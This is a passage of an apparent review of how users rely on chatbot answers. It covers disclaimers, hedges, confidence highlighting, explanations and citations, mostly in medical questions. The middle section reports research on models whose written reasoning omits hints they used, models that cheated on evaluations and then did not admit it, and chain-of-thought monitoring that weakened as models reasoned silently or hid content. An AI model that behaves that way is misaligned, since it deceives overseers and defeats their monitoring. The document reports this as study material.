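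Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, studied disclaimers attached to particular answers. In August 2025 they asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short AI-written conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the conversations had a disclaimer. The researchers classed the advice as accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five, but no clinician reviewed their assessment.

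The results for disclaimers were mixed. Between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, and between 41% and about 88% after an answer without one. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the researchers did not test every kind of advice both with and without a disclaimer. Four of the five inaccurate answers had no disclaimer, so if people sought a second opinion because the advice looked wrong, that would hide any effect the disclaimers had. The study therefore can't establish whether disclaimers work.

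The study is more informative about tone. Some answers were meant to sound confident and others tentative, but participants heard little difference. On a seven-point scale of how confident the answers sounded, accurate answers averaged 5.4 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording, while inaccurate ones averaged 4.0 and 4.1. Participants seem to have rated how believable the advice was rather than how it was phrased. The researchers did not check that the two tones differed, so the tentative wording may have been too subtle. One tentative answer said a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants agreed that this inaccurate advice was accurate.

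*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides a stronger test of disclaimers because it measured what people did with a chatbot's advice. The researchers asked 400 US crowdworkers to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to count by eye the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad and counted only cases where it differed from the participant's first answer.

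On the logic questions, people who saw plain advice adopted it 66% of the time when it was right and resisted it 44% of the time when it was wrong. A second group also saw a sentence asking them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. They adopted right advice 71% of the time and resisted wrong advice 56% of the time. The ratio of right advice taken to wrong advice taken improved significantly (*p* = 0.04), which no other measure in the experiment achieved. The ratio did not improve significantly on the jar task.

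That is the best result for a disclaimer in any of these studies, but it rests on two questions, and the participants saw the disclaimer only a few times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. This could happen to someone who has seen the same disclaimer under a large number of good answers.

### Highlighting the doubtful words

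A warning about the whole answer leaves the user to find the error. Highlighting is meant to show where the error is by colouring words the model gave a low probability. A third group in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw advice with words in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

On the logic questions, this group resisted wrong advice 62% of the time, up from 44%. They adopted right advice 52% of the time, down from 66%, but this drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.1). In the jar task, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice, from 47% to 30%. People with highlighted advice also rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

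The value of that trade depends on how often the advice is right. In the experiment it was right about half the time. Suppose a chatbot is right in 90 out of every 100 cases where a user's first answer differs from its advice. If the percentages for the logic questions carried over, highlighting would lead users to follow about two fewer pieces of wrong advice and about 13 fewer pieces of right advice. The two effects would be equal only if the chatbot were right in about 56% of such cases. The estimate is rough because the loss of right advice is uncertain.

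In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a heat map over individual words. The heat map made people agree with the chatbot more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less sure of their own answers. The diagram also led people to do fewer internet searches and open fewer of the links provided. None of the three displays reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers.

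The two experiments differ in many ways, including the questions, the model and the design of the highlighting, and neither experiment explains why their results conflict. One possible explanation is that most words in a long answer have no colour, and readers take those words as confirmed. That would be a mistake, because token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. In the losartan answer, software might highlight "maximum" and leave the wrong "150" plain.

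Highlighting could work better if the colours were based on a check of each statement. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues (2025), who coloured phrases by how factual they were and found that this made answers easier for users to validate. It also made users trust the chatbot more, which is an advantage only if the colours are accurate.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary words, which need no explanation or extra space on the screen. Small differences in wording greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Reliance was 16 percentage points higher with "fairly" than with "pretty", a difference that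 developers would probably not expect.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on fuller answers that came with sources. In September 2023, they asked 404 US crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Participants could use the internet, and most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced that July, chosen so that half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so, like Warren and colleagues' labels, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

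The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with it 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw no hedges, and they answered 73% of the questions correctly instead of 64%. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. People who had no chatbot, and mostly searched the internet, got 74% right, so the first-person hedges only raised accuracy to about the level people reached without the chatbot.

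The hedges made participants less accurate when the chatbot was right. Within the first-person group, accuracy on those questions was 92% without a hedge and 89% with one. When the chatbot was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects within their group, lowering accuracy from 95% to 83% when the chatbot was right and raising it from 33% to 48% when it was wrong. These comparisons were exploratory, and when the chatbot was right, the first-person group as a whole did no worse than people who saw no hedges.

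Taken at face value, those figures imply that a first-person hedge does more good than harm only if more than about 26% of the answers carrying it are wrong. The threshold for an impersonal hedge is about 43%. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would therefore make its users slightly less accurate by hedging every answer, so it would have to hedge selectively.

On their own, chatbots are bad at warning users which answers may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. The hedges were useful, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong. But about 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong, so users could not safely trust an answer just because it had no hedge. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

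Many of those errors came from questions that left out essential information, just as the losartan question leaves out the diagnosis. When models answered such questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 6% of these answers. For the patient, "assuming you take it for heart failure" would have been more useful than a hedge or a percentage, because he knows whether that is why he takes it.

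Hedges may also be unpopular. Kim and colleagues' participants were less inclined to use the chatbot when it hedged in the first person, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges. Some suspected that the hedges were there to avoid liability, which would give a user little reason to doubt the particular answer. Microsoft, where most of the research team worked, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance for AI products. The company also warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells them to test these measures with the product's actual users.

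## Explanations and sources attached to an answer

A percentage or a hedge can make a user doubt an answer, but an explanation or a source gives the user something to test. For example, a link to the product information would have let the man taking losartan read the dose limits himself. Whether such material helps people tell right answers from wrong ones depends a good deal on what it contains.

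### A case, an account and a document

An explanation attached to an answer can be a **case for the answer**, which gives facts and arguments that support it, or an **account of the model's process**, which describes what made the model give this answer and not another. The two look alike on a screen. A citation gives the user a **document** to open and compare with the answer.

The losartan answer could come with a case for it, an account of where it came from, or a document such as the US label. The case might be "Higher doses block more of the hormone that narrows blood vessels." This sounds medical but doesn't help users judge the answer, since it would support 200 mg just as well. The account might be "The number came from a text about heart failure." This would reveal the mistake at once, but users cannot count on getting an account.

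An explanation can support an answer without describing how the model reached it, because the model writes explanations the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely text. After "The maximum is 150 mg", a likely continuation is a sentence that supports that figure. The model does not have to inspect the calculations that produced the number to write that sentence. Similarly, a pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour can write out a correct derivation afterwards.

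*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a model can argue for a wrong answer. For an experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o explain why the wrong answer to each question was correct, and did the same for the right answer. When participants saw these explanations without sources, they rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

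Many users read a chatbot's justification of an answer as a description of how it produced that answer. The same team watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024, and nine of them thought its responses included a somewhat faithful explanation of how it had reached its answers, especially when it showed steps or sources. Three disagreed. One said the model was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

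*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides explainability research into local explainability, the study of why a model gave a particular output, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of its inner workings. Mechanistic interpretability requires access to the model's internals, which a patient using a chatbot on a phone does not have.

The patient may not need an account. He wants to know whether he can safely take three tablets, and a sound case that he could check would settle that. An account matters more to the provider, or to a hospital that runs the chatbot, because staff who know why it gave 150 mg are more likely to prevent the same mistake.

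### Testing for faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Researchers cannot judge it from the text alone, so they change something in the question and see whether the explanation mentions the change. In most of these tests, the explanation is the **chain of thought**, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with a hint about the answer, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote a false justification for the answer and didn't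 mention the hint.

In a conversation about medicines, the hint may well come from the user. If the man had written, "My brother takes 150 mg, is that the maximum?", the chatbot might have based its answer on that remark while its explanation mentioned only hormones and blood vessels. He would then have taken the answer as independent confirmation when it only repeated his own guess.

The hint test probably understates faithfulness. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were rated faithful on other measures. So a score of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of explanations were false. A test that only counts mentions also can't distinguish leaving out an influence from inventing a reason.

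Asking the model afterwards what it did is not a reliable alternative. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, in 475 runs each. All five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers online. When the institute asked them about it, they described the misconduct and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some models had written hardly any reasoning for the step in question.

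### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

A chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have solved the problem without it. The written steps then have to include part of the calculation, so the reader can see some of how the model reached its answer. Frontier models need these steps for fewer and fewer problems.

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about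 six minutes at most.

If a model solves a problem this way, without written reasoning, any steps it prints afterwards can't be a record of such reasoning, though they may still support the answer well. This was probably always true of explanations for simple facts, such as the usual dose of a common drug. If the result carries over from mathematics, it now also applies to harder questions, such as how four medicines interact or how much tax is due on a pension.

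AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

The Russian business magazine Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which links the loss of transparency to the models' greater ability, design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, a disadvantage for a company that answers millions of questions.

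Users often do not see a model's full chain of thought. As of May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the raw text, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Some of Anthropic's models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted it by default. A summary may be easier to read, but it can introduce further differences between the account and how the model reached its answer.

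Showing users more of a chatbot's reasoning would not necessarily help them judge its answers. In a simulated security task that Exame describes, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why detection fell or give the number of records. In other experiments, the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Still, if a plausible rationale can mislead a model used only to find violations, a plausible medical explanation can probably mislead a patient.

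### What explanations and sources do to users' judgement

An unfaithful explanation could still help a user judge the answer. Kim and Vaughan's team measured this in August 2024 with 308 US adults and an imaginary chatbot called Theta, whose text came from ChatGPT-4o and whose links came from the search engine Perplexity. Participants answered two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly.

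Each participant saw eight of Theta's answers, four right and four wrong. In each group of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources, and one with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet and didn't tell them how often Theta was right. The last two columns of the table are this reference's calculations from the measured results.

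| What came with the answer | Users right when the chatbot was right | Users right when it was wrong | Overall, if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | Overall, if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

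Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. An explanation without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. One would expect both to rise if people cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Sources had a more useful effect. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was (*p* = 0.002). It is unusual for a feature to improve people's responses to both right and wrong answers, since confidence labels and hedges mostly made people warier of all answers or did not make them warier at all.

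Even so, users with sources alone accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants' confidence in their own answers averaged 4.92 out of 7 with a bare answer, 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with sources and an explanation. After a bare wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. A follow-up question would have given the man with the tablets a chance to mention why he takes them.

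The sources' content seems to explain part of their effect. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the large majority who opened none. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. But 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. Another 29 gave a much worse reason, that the answer had no sources.

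These sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked them and found that all were real and relevant, and generally accurate. The researchers warn that broken or irrelevant links would presumably not help, and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

The earlier study of 16 ChatGPT users gives little reason to expect that asking for more explanation helps much. After a first attempt at each question, participants made follow-up requests, such as "Explain step by step" or a request for sources. Participants kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

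### When to leave the explanation out

Adding sources improved both figures in the table, with or without an explanation, so a designer who has good sources should show them. The case for also including an explanation is less clear. Adding one to the sources made users right 6.5 points more often when the chatbot was right, but 8.7 points less often when it was wrong.

If the chatbot is right for a share *a* of questions, sources alone give better overall accuracy only when

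(1 − *a*) × 8.7 > *a* × 6.5

which means when *a* is below about 57%. Few providers would release a medical chatbot that was wrong that often. At any accuracy a provider would find acceptable, then, removing the explanations would leave users with more wrong conclusions in total.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though, and taking too much of a drug can be much worse than doubting a correct dose and phoning a pharmacist. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 90% are right, removing the explanations would lead users to accept about 9 fewer of the 100 wrong answers but reject about 58 more of the 900 right ones. Removing them is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 6.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If 95% of the answers are right, it has to be about 14 times as harmful.

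For a question about the maximum dose of a drug, a ratio of 7 or even 14 is plausible. Such a ratio is harder to justify when rejecting a right answer is also dangerous, as with the warning about losartan in pregnancy. The best choice therefore differs between questions that the same person might ask the same chatbot minutes apart.

The thresholds are rough because each percentage comes from 308 answers. If the answers are treated as independent, each of the two differences has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true break-even could be far from 57%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a chatbot that was usually right. The questions were hard and had surprising answers, and participants overruled at least a fifth of Theta's right answers in every condition. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, anyone who accepted every answer would beat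 all four groups in the table, but would catch no errors.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction.

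When an answer was wrong, participants were right 30.3% of the time if its explanation was contradictory and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent (*p* = 0.002). With no explanation, they were right about 27% of the time, so a contradiction roughly offset the harm done by an explanation. About 70% of participants still agreed with an answer that its own numbers contradicted.

The researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random. They occurred in only three questions, and these questions may have been easier for other reasons. The explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. A patient would find it much harder to notice that a long answer about losartan gives a dose of 150 mg at the top and, six paragraphs later, a limit of 100 mg for high blood pressure.

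Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would have an advantage over colouring improbable words, because a contradiction proves that at least one statement is wrong. However, it would miss explanations that are wrong but contain no contradictions, which is the kind that misled people most.

### How a chatbot finds and cites a source

A model without access to documents can produce a plausible author, title, journal and year even if no such article exists. To help the model cite real documents more reliably, developers connect it to a search system, a method called **retrieval-augmented generation**.

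*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual way a model answers from source texts. Software first divides the texts into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. The model receives the question and those passages, and uses the passages to write an answer. The developer can update the documents without retraining the model, which is important when a drug's label changes.

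Answers can still contain errors. For the losartan question, the search might return the passage on heart failure, because it also covers the drug's maximum dose. If the software had separated that text from its heading, the passage might not contain the words "heart failure". The model might also be given the right passage but misstate it, or answer from its training instead.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs* compared methods for writing cited answers to patients' questions about their hospital stay, based on their clinical notes. In one, the model writes the answer and its citations together. In another, it writes the answer first and then adds citations. In a third, it receives a fixed set of sentences to cite and may use only those. All three could produce the same answer with the same citation numbers, so a reader could not tell which method the system used.

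### Three ways a citation fails

The most basic failure is citing a source that does not exist. Anyone who looks for the source can easily detect this, because they will find nothing or an error page. The failure is less obvious when the chatbot names an article without a link, because a patient who can't find the article may assume it is in a medical library he cannot use.

Sometimes the source exists but does not support the claim. It may cover the right drug but omit the maximum dose, or give a different figure. The user can find this out only by reading and understanding the document, which takes more time and knowledge than clicking on a link.

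The third failure is a citation that the system attaches after it has formed the answer. Suppose the chatbot first produces "150 mg" from memory and then searches for support. A search for "losartan 150 mg" could well return the official British product information, which does contain the figure, but under heart failure. A search for the maximum dose in high blood pressure would have been more likely to find the limit of 100 mg. A system that looks only for support may never retrieve the evidence against its answer.

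A chatbot can write an answer first and then search for a document that supports it. The citation can still be good evidence, but a user who sees it may wrongly believe that the chatbot based its answer on that document.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds another criterion to whether a source exists and supports the answer, which is whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. The paragraph on heart failure is not adequate for a patient with high blood pressure. Software can check whether a page exists, and another model can compare the page with a sentence, but neither can judge adequacy without knowing the diagnosis.

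### How often citations fail

Early chatbots often invented references. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, a 2023 study, examined 115 references in medical texts written by the original ChatGPT and found that 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but contained errors, and 7% were real and accurate.

Once chatbots could search the web, researchers shifted from checking whether a source existed to checking whether it supported the claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, the largest medical test of this kind. The test prompts a model with a medical question and a request for sources. Software then splits the response into single medical statements and downloads the cited pages, and another model checks whether any of the pages supports each statement.

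SourceCheckup reports statement-level support, the percentage of statements that at least one source in the response supports, and response-level support, the percentage of responses in which every statement has such support. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search did best, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

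Together, those two numbers suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the responses. If each statement in a five-statement response had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of responses would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's were. Some of the others must therefore have had far more than 30% of their statements unsupported. A user who checks one citation and finds it sound has some reason to trust the others in the same response more.

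An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, a model may give the right dose but cite a page that doesn't mention it. The judging model can also make mistakes, although doctors who independently assessed a sample reached similar conclusions. The figures measure how often a reader who follows the link would find no support for the statement.

Newer models answer medical questions far better, but their references have improved less. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the average of senior trainee surgeons on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, yet one third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, with right and wrong answers alike. A bad reference is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and a user who rejected every answer with a bad reference would reject many right ones.

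*Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* examined the references that two models gave in 27 tasks about PET/CT, a type of medical scan. GPT-5.3 gave a reference that apparently did not exist in two tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in three. All the references were fully valid in only nine tasks for GPT-5.3 and ten for DeepSeek-R1. The most common fault was an outdated link or a reference too general to be useful, such as the title of a whole manual. In other tasks, the researchers could find the article only by searching by hand. With 27 tasks, the difference between the two models is too small to be meaningful, but invented references were clearly the smaller part of the problem for both.

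One of the references DeepSeek-R1 invented looked genuine, with a specific title about prostate cancer scans, a named author, a leading journal and the year 2017. A specialist might find it more convincing because they recognise the author's name.

Professionals can make an answer's references worse as well as better. *Evolving Consultation* studied eye doctors who answered clinical questions with help from GPT-4o. In the doctors' assisted answers, 44% of references were hallucinated, compared with 5% in GPT-4o's own answers. The researchers did not test this difference statistically. They suggest that doctors may have replaced references to Japanese textbooks with ones that looked more authoritative. If so, the doctors were asking for references to fit text they had already written, which resembles the citation-afterwards method and makes a model likely to invent references.

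Error rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because some researchers switch search off. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions, and describes its result as a conservative baseline. A patient using a chatbot with web search would probably see fewer invented sources than such studies suggest, but a larger share of real sources that don't support the claim.

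Whether a user gets references can depend on the product and on how they ask. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, researchers asked nine chatbots questions about surgery. ChatGPT-5 and three other chatbots gave no references unprompted, while the version of ChatGPT-5 that reasons before answering always gave some. All nine gave references when asked. Asking for references is an easy habit to recommend to patients, but a chatbot told to cite sources may do so even when it has no suitable one.

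Specialised tools may provide better references. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* tested models on topics in eye medicine, and OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians, scored highest for references that were real and relevant. The comparison covered only a few topics, and its results are of limited use to a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot.

### The quality of the sources themselves

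A real source that supports a claim may still be a poor one, such as an old blog post. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in answer to 30 questions in July 2025. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, for a maximum total of 20.

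ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 15.48, and the Chinese chatbot Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. The number of references varied more, from an average of 2.1 for DeepSeek-V3 to 9.5 for ChatGPT and exactly ten every time for Claude. The researchers also asked each question five more times in fresh conversations to see whether the number of references stayed the same. They did not check whether the chatbots cited the same sources each time, so Claude's perfect consistency score shows only that it always gave ten references.

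A model's authority score was a poor guide to its other scores. Qwen3 had the second-highest score for authority, 3.22 out of 4, but the lowest scores for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). Mistral's model had the lowest score for authority (2.36) but nearly the highest for relevance (3.48). A user who looks only for an impressive name, such as a university or a government department, could easily prefer the less useful references.

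The scoring method may explain part of this. Ouyang and Narechania gave the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance to sources that did not exist or would not open, but scored the other criteria from whatever details the chatbot supplied. An invented article with a recent date and a famous journal could therefore get 14 out of 20, more than the average for all Hunyuan-TurboS references, real and invented. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that the criteria were designed for sources that exist, and call for new criteria.

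The questions covered sports, politics, geography, science and literature, so the rankings may not hold for medicine, law or finance. One researcher did most of the scoring, and a second settled the final marks. They judged each source by its general quality and its fit with the topic, without checking it against the sentence it followed. The British product information for losartan would therefore score close to 20 even if the sentence citing it gave the wrong dose.

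## Whether users check answers, and what makes them check

A good source protects the man taking losartan only if he opens it and compares the doses. The worked example in the opening section used an invented rate, with users checking a quarter of a chatbot's answers. Measured rates range from about an eighth to about two thirds, depending on what researchers count as a check and whether they ask users about checking or observe it.

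### What people say and what they do

Users tend to report high rates of checking in surveys. Pyae asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they double-check information before acting on it, and 67.3% agreed while 10.5% disagreed. In the same survey, 68.0% said they always verify facts, 51.6% said they always verify numbers, and 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

Respondents had to decide for themselves what "double-check" meant. One might open the package leaflet, while another might ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" Some probably also overstated how much they check, because people feel they ought to do it. Pyae acknowledges this risk.

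Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots. They asked the students to judge how accurate each answer was, but didn't mention the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's sources, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references.

These students were told to evaluate accuracy, so they probably clicked more than usual. The paper doesn't specify whether the click rate is a share of references or of answers. If it is a share of references, 12% of ChatGPT's average of 9.5 references per answer is about one source, which is a fair amount of checking.

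Counting clicks on sources also misses any checking that people do elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed an answer to each, three right and three wrong. A browser extension recorded every page that participants opened.

Participants opened at least one other source for 62% to 64% of the answers, which is close to what Pyae's respondents claimed. People probably check less often in everyday use, because every question page had a "Web Search" button, participants knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install it.

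The chatbot gave links with its answers, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from these links. People who wanted to check an answer nearly always ran their own search, so a low click rate is weak evidence that people aren't checking. But it suggests that many users will never see a chatbot's sources, however good they are.

People differed greatly in how often they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet when participants described their approach in writing, the researchers classed 115 of them as people who check under certain conditions. Many seem to have overestimated how selective they were.

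Some people never check the chatbot's answers and so are exposed to every error it makes, which an average rate of checking doesn't show. They may not feel at risk, since nearly all the chatbot users in Warren and colleagues' survey had some confidence in their own judgement of its accuracy.

Participants were also no more likely to visit a website to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.92). They checked this way more often when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot (*p* = 0.007), but this belief was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, because it was associated with rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones.

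Visiting more websites did not predict better answers either. The questions may have been unusually hard to answer by searching, because the researchers chose ones on which sources conflict. For instance, some sources still rank Venezuela's plant life above Colombia's.

The data give little support for the paper's suggestion to use a second AI tool to verify the first. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than they usually did. This suggests that the overall result reflects a difference between people rather than a benefit of checking.

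### Whether trust reduces checking

The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust a chatbot check it less. Pyae found no relationship between trust and checking (*r* = 0.01), but in *The Decision to Verify* people with higher trust were much less likely to visit ordinary websites (*p* < 0.001) or other AI tools (*p* = 0.003). If trust does reduce checking, a provider that wins its users' trust also weakens their oversight.

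Part of the explanation may be how Pyae's respondents understood "double-check". In *The Decision to Verify*, people with higher trust opened fewer outside sources but were more likely to send messages to the chatbot. If Pyae's respondents counted both actions as double-checking, the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

The near-zero correlation Pyae found between trust and checking is also less certain than it looks. He measured each with a single question, and random error in such answers pulls a correlation towards zero. Excluding five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions changed the correlation from 0.01 to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey makes a strong negative relationship unlikely, but a modest one could easily exist.

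The samples differed too. About 70% of Pyae's respondents were students, and three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, where people learn to check results routinely. One respondent reported usually trusting the chatbot but always checking. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* were 19 to 78 years old, with an average age of 46.

Finally, low trust may be a result of checking rather than a cause of it. *The Decision to Verify* measured trust after the six questions, and the chatbot had got half of them wrong. Anyone who looked up the answers could have discovered this and might have reported less trust as a result. The trust questions were about chatbots in general, but a bad experience five minutes earlier could still have influenced the responses.

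Logged visits are better evidence of checking than survey answers, so trust probably reduces checking against outside sources. The size of the effect is uncertain because neither study randomly raised or lowered participants' trust.

### Following wrong advice

In some experiments, people have only their own judgement to check the chatbot's answers against. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Anyone can check the answer in a few seconds by adding up the prices.

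In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

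The second figure is easy to misread because it covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Of all the puzzles where wrong advice was available, they followed it on about 42%. Many people also reach the same wrong answer unaided. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as having followed its advice.

The effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, they got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25. Average confidence was 77% with access and 65% without, and it didn't fall reliably among people who had received more wrong advice.

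In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, an improvement most labels and hedges did not produce.

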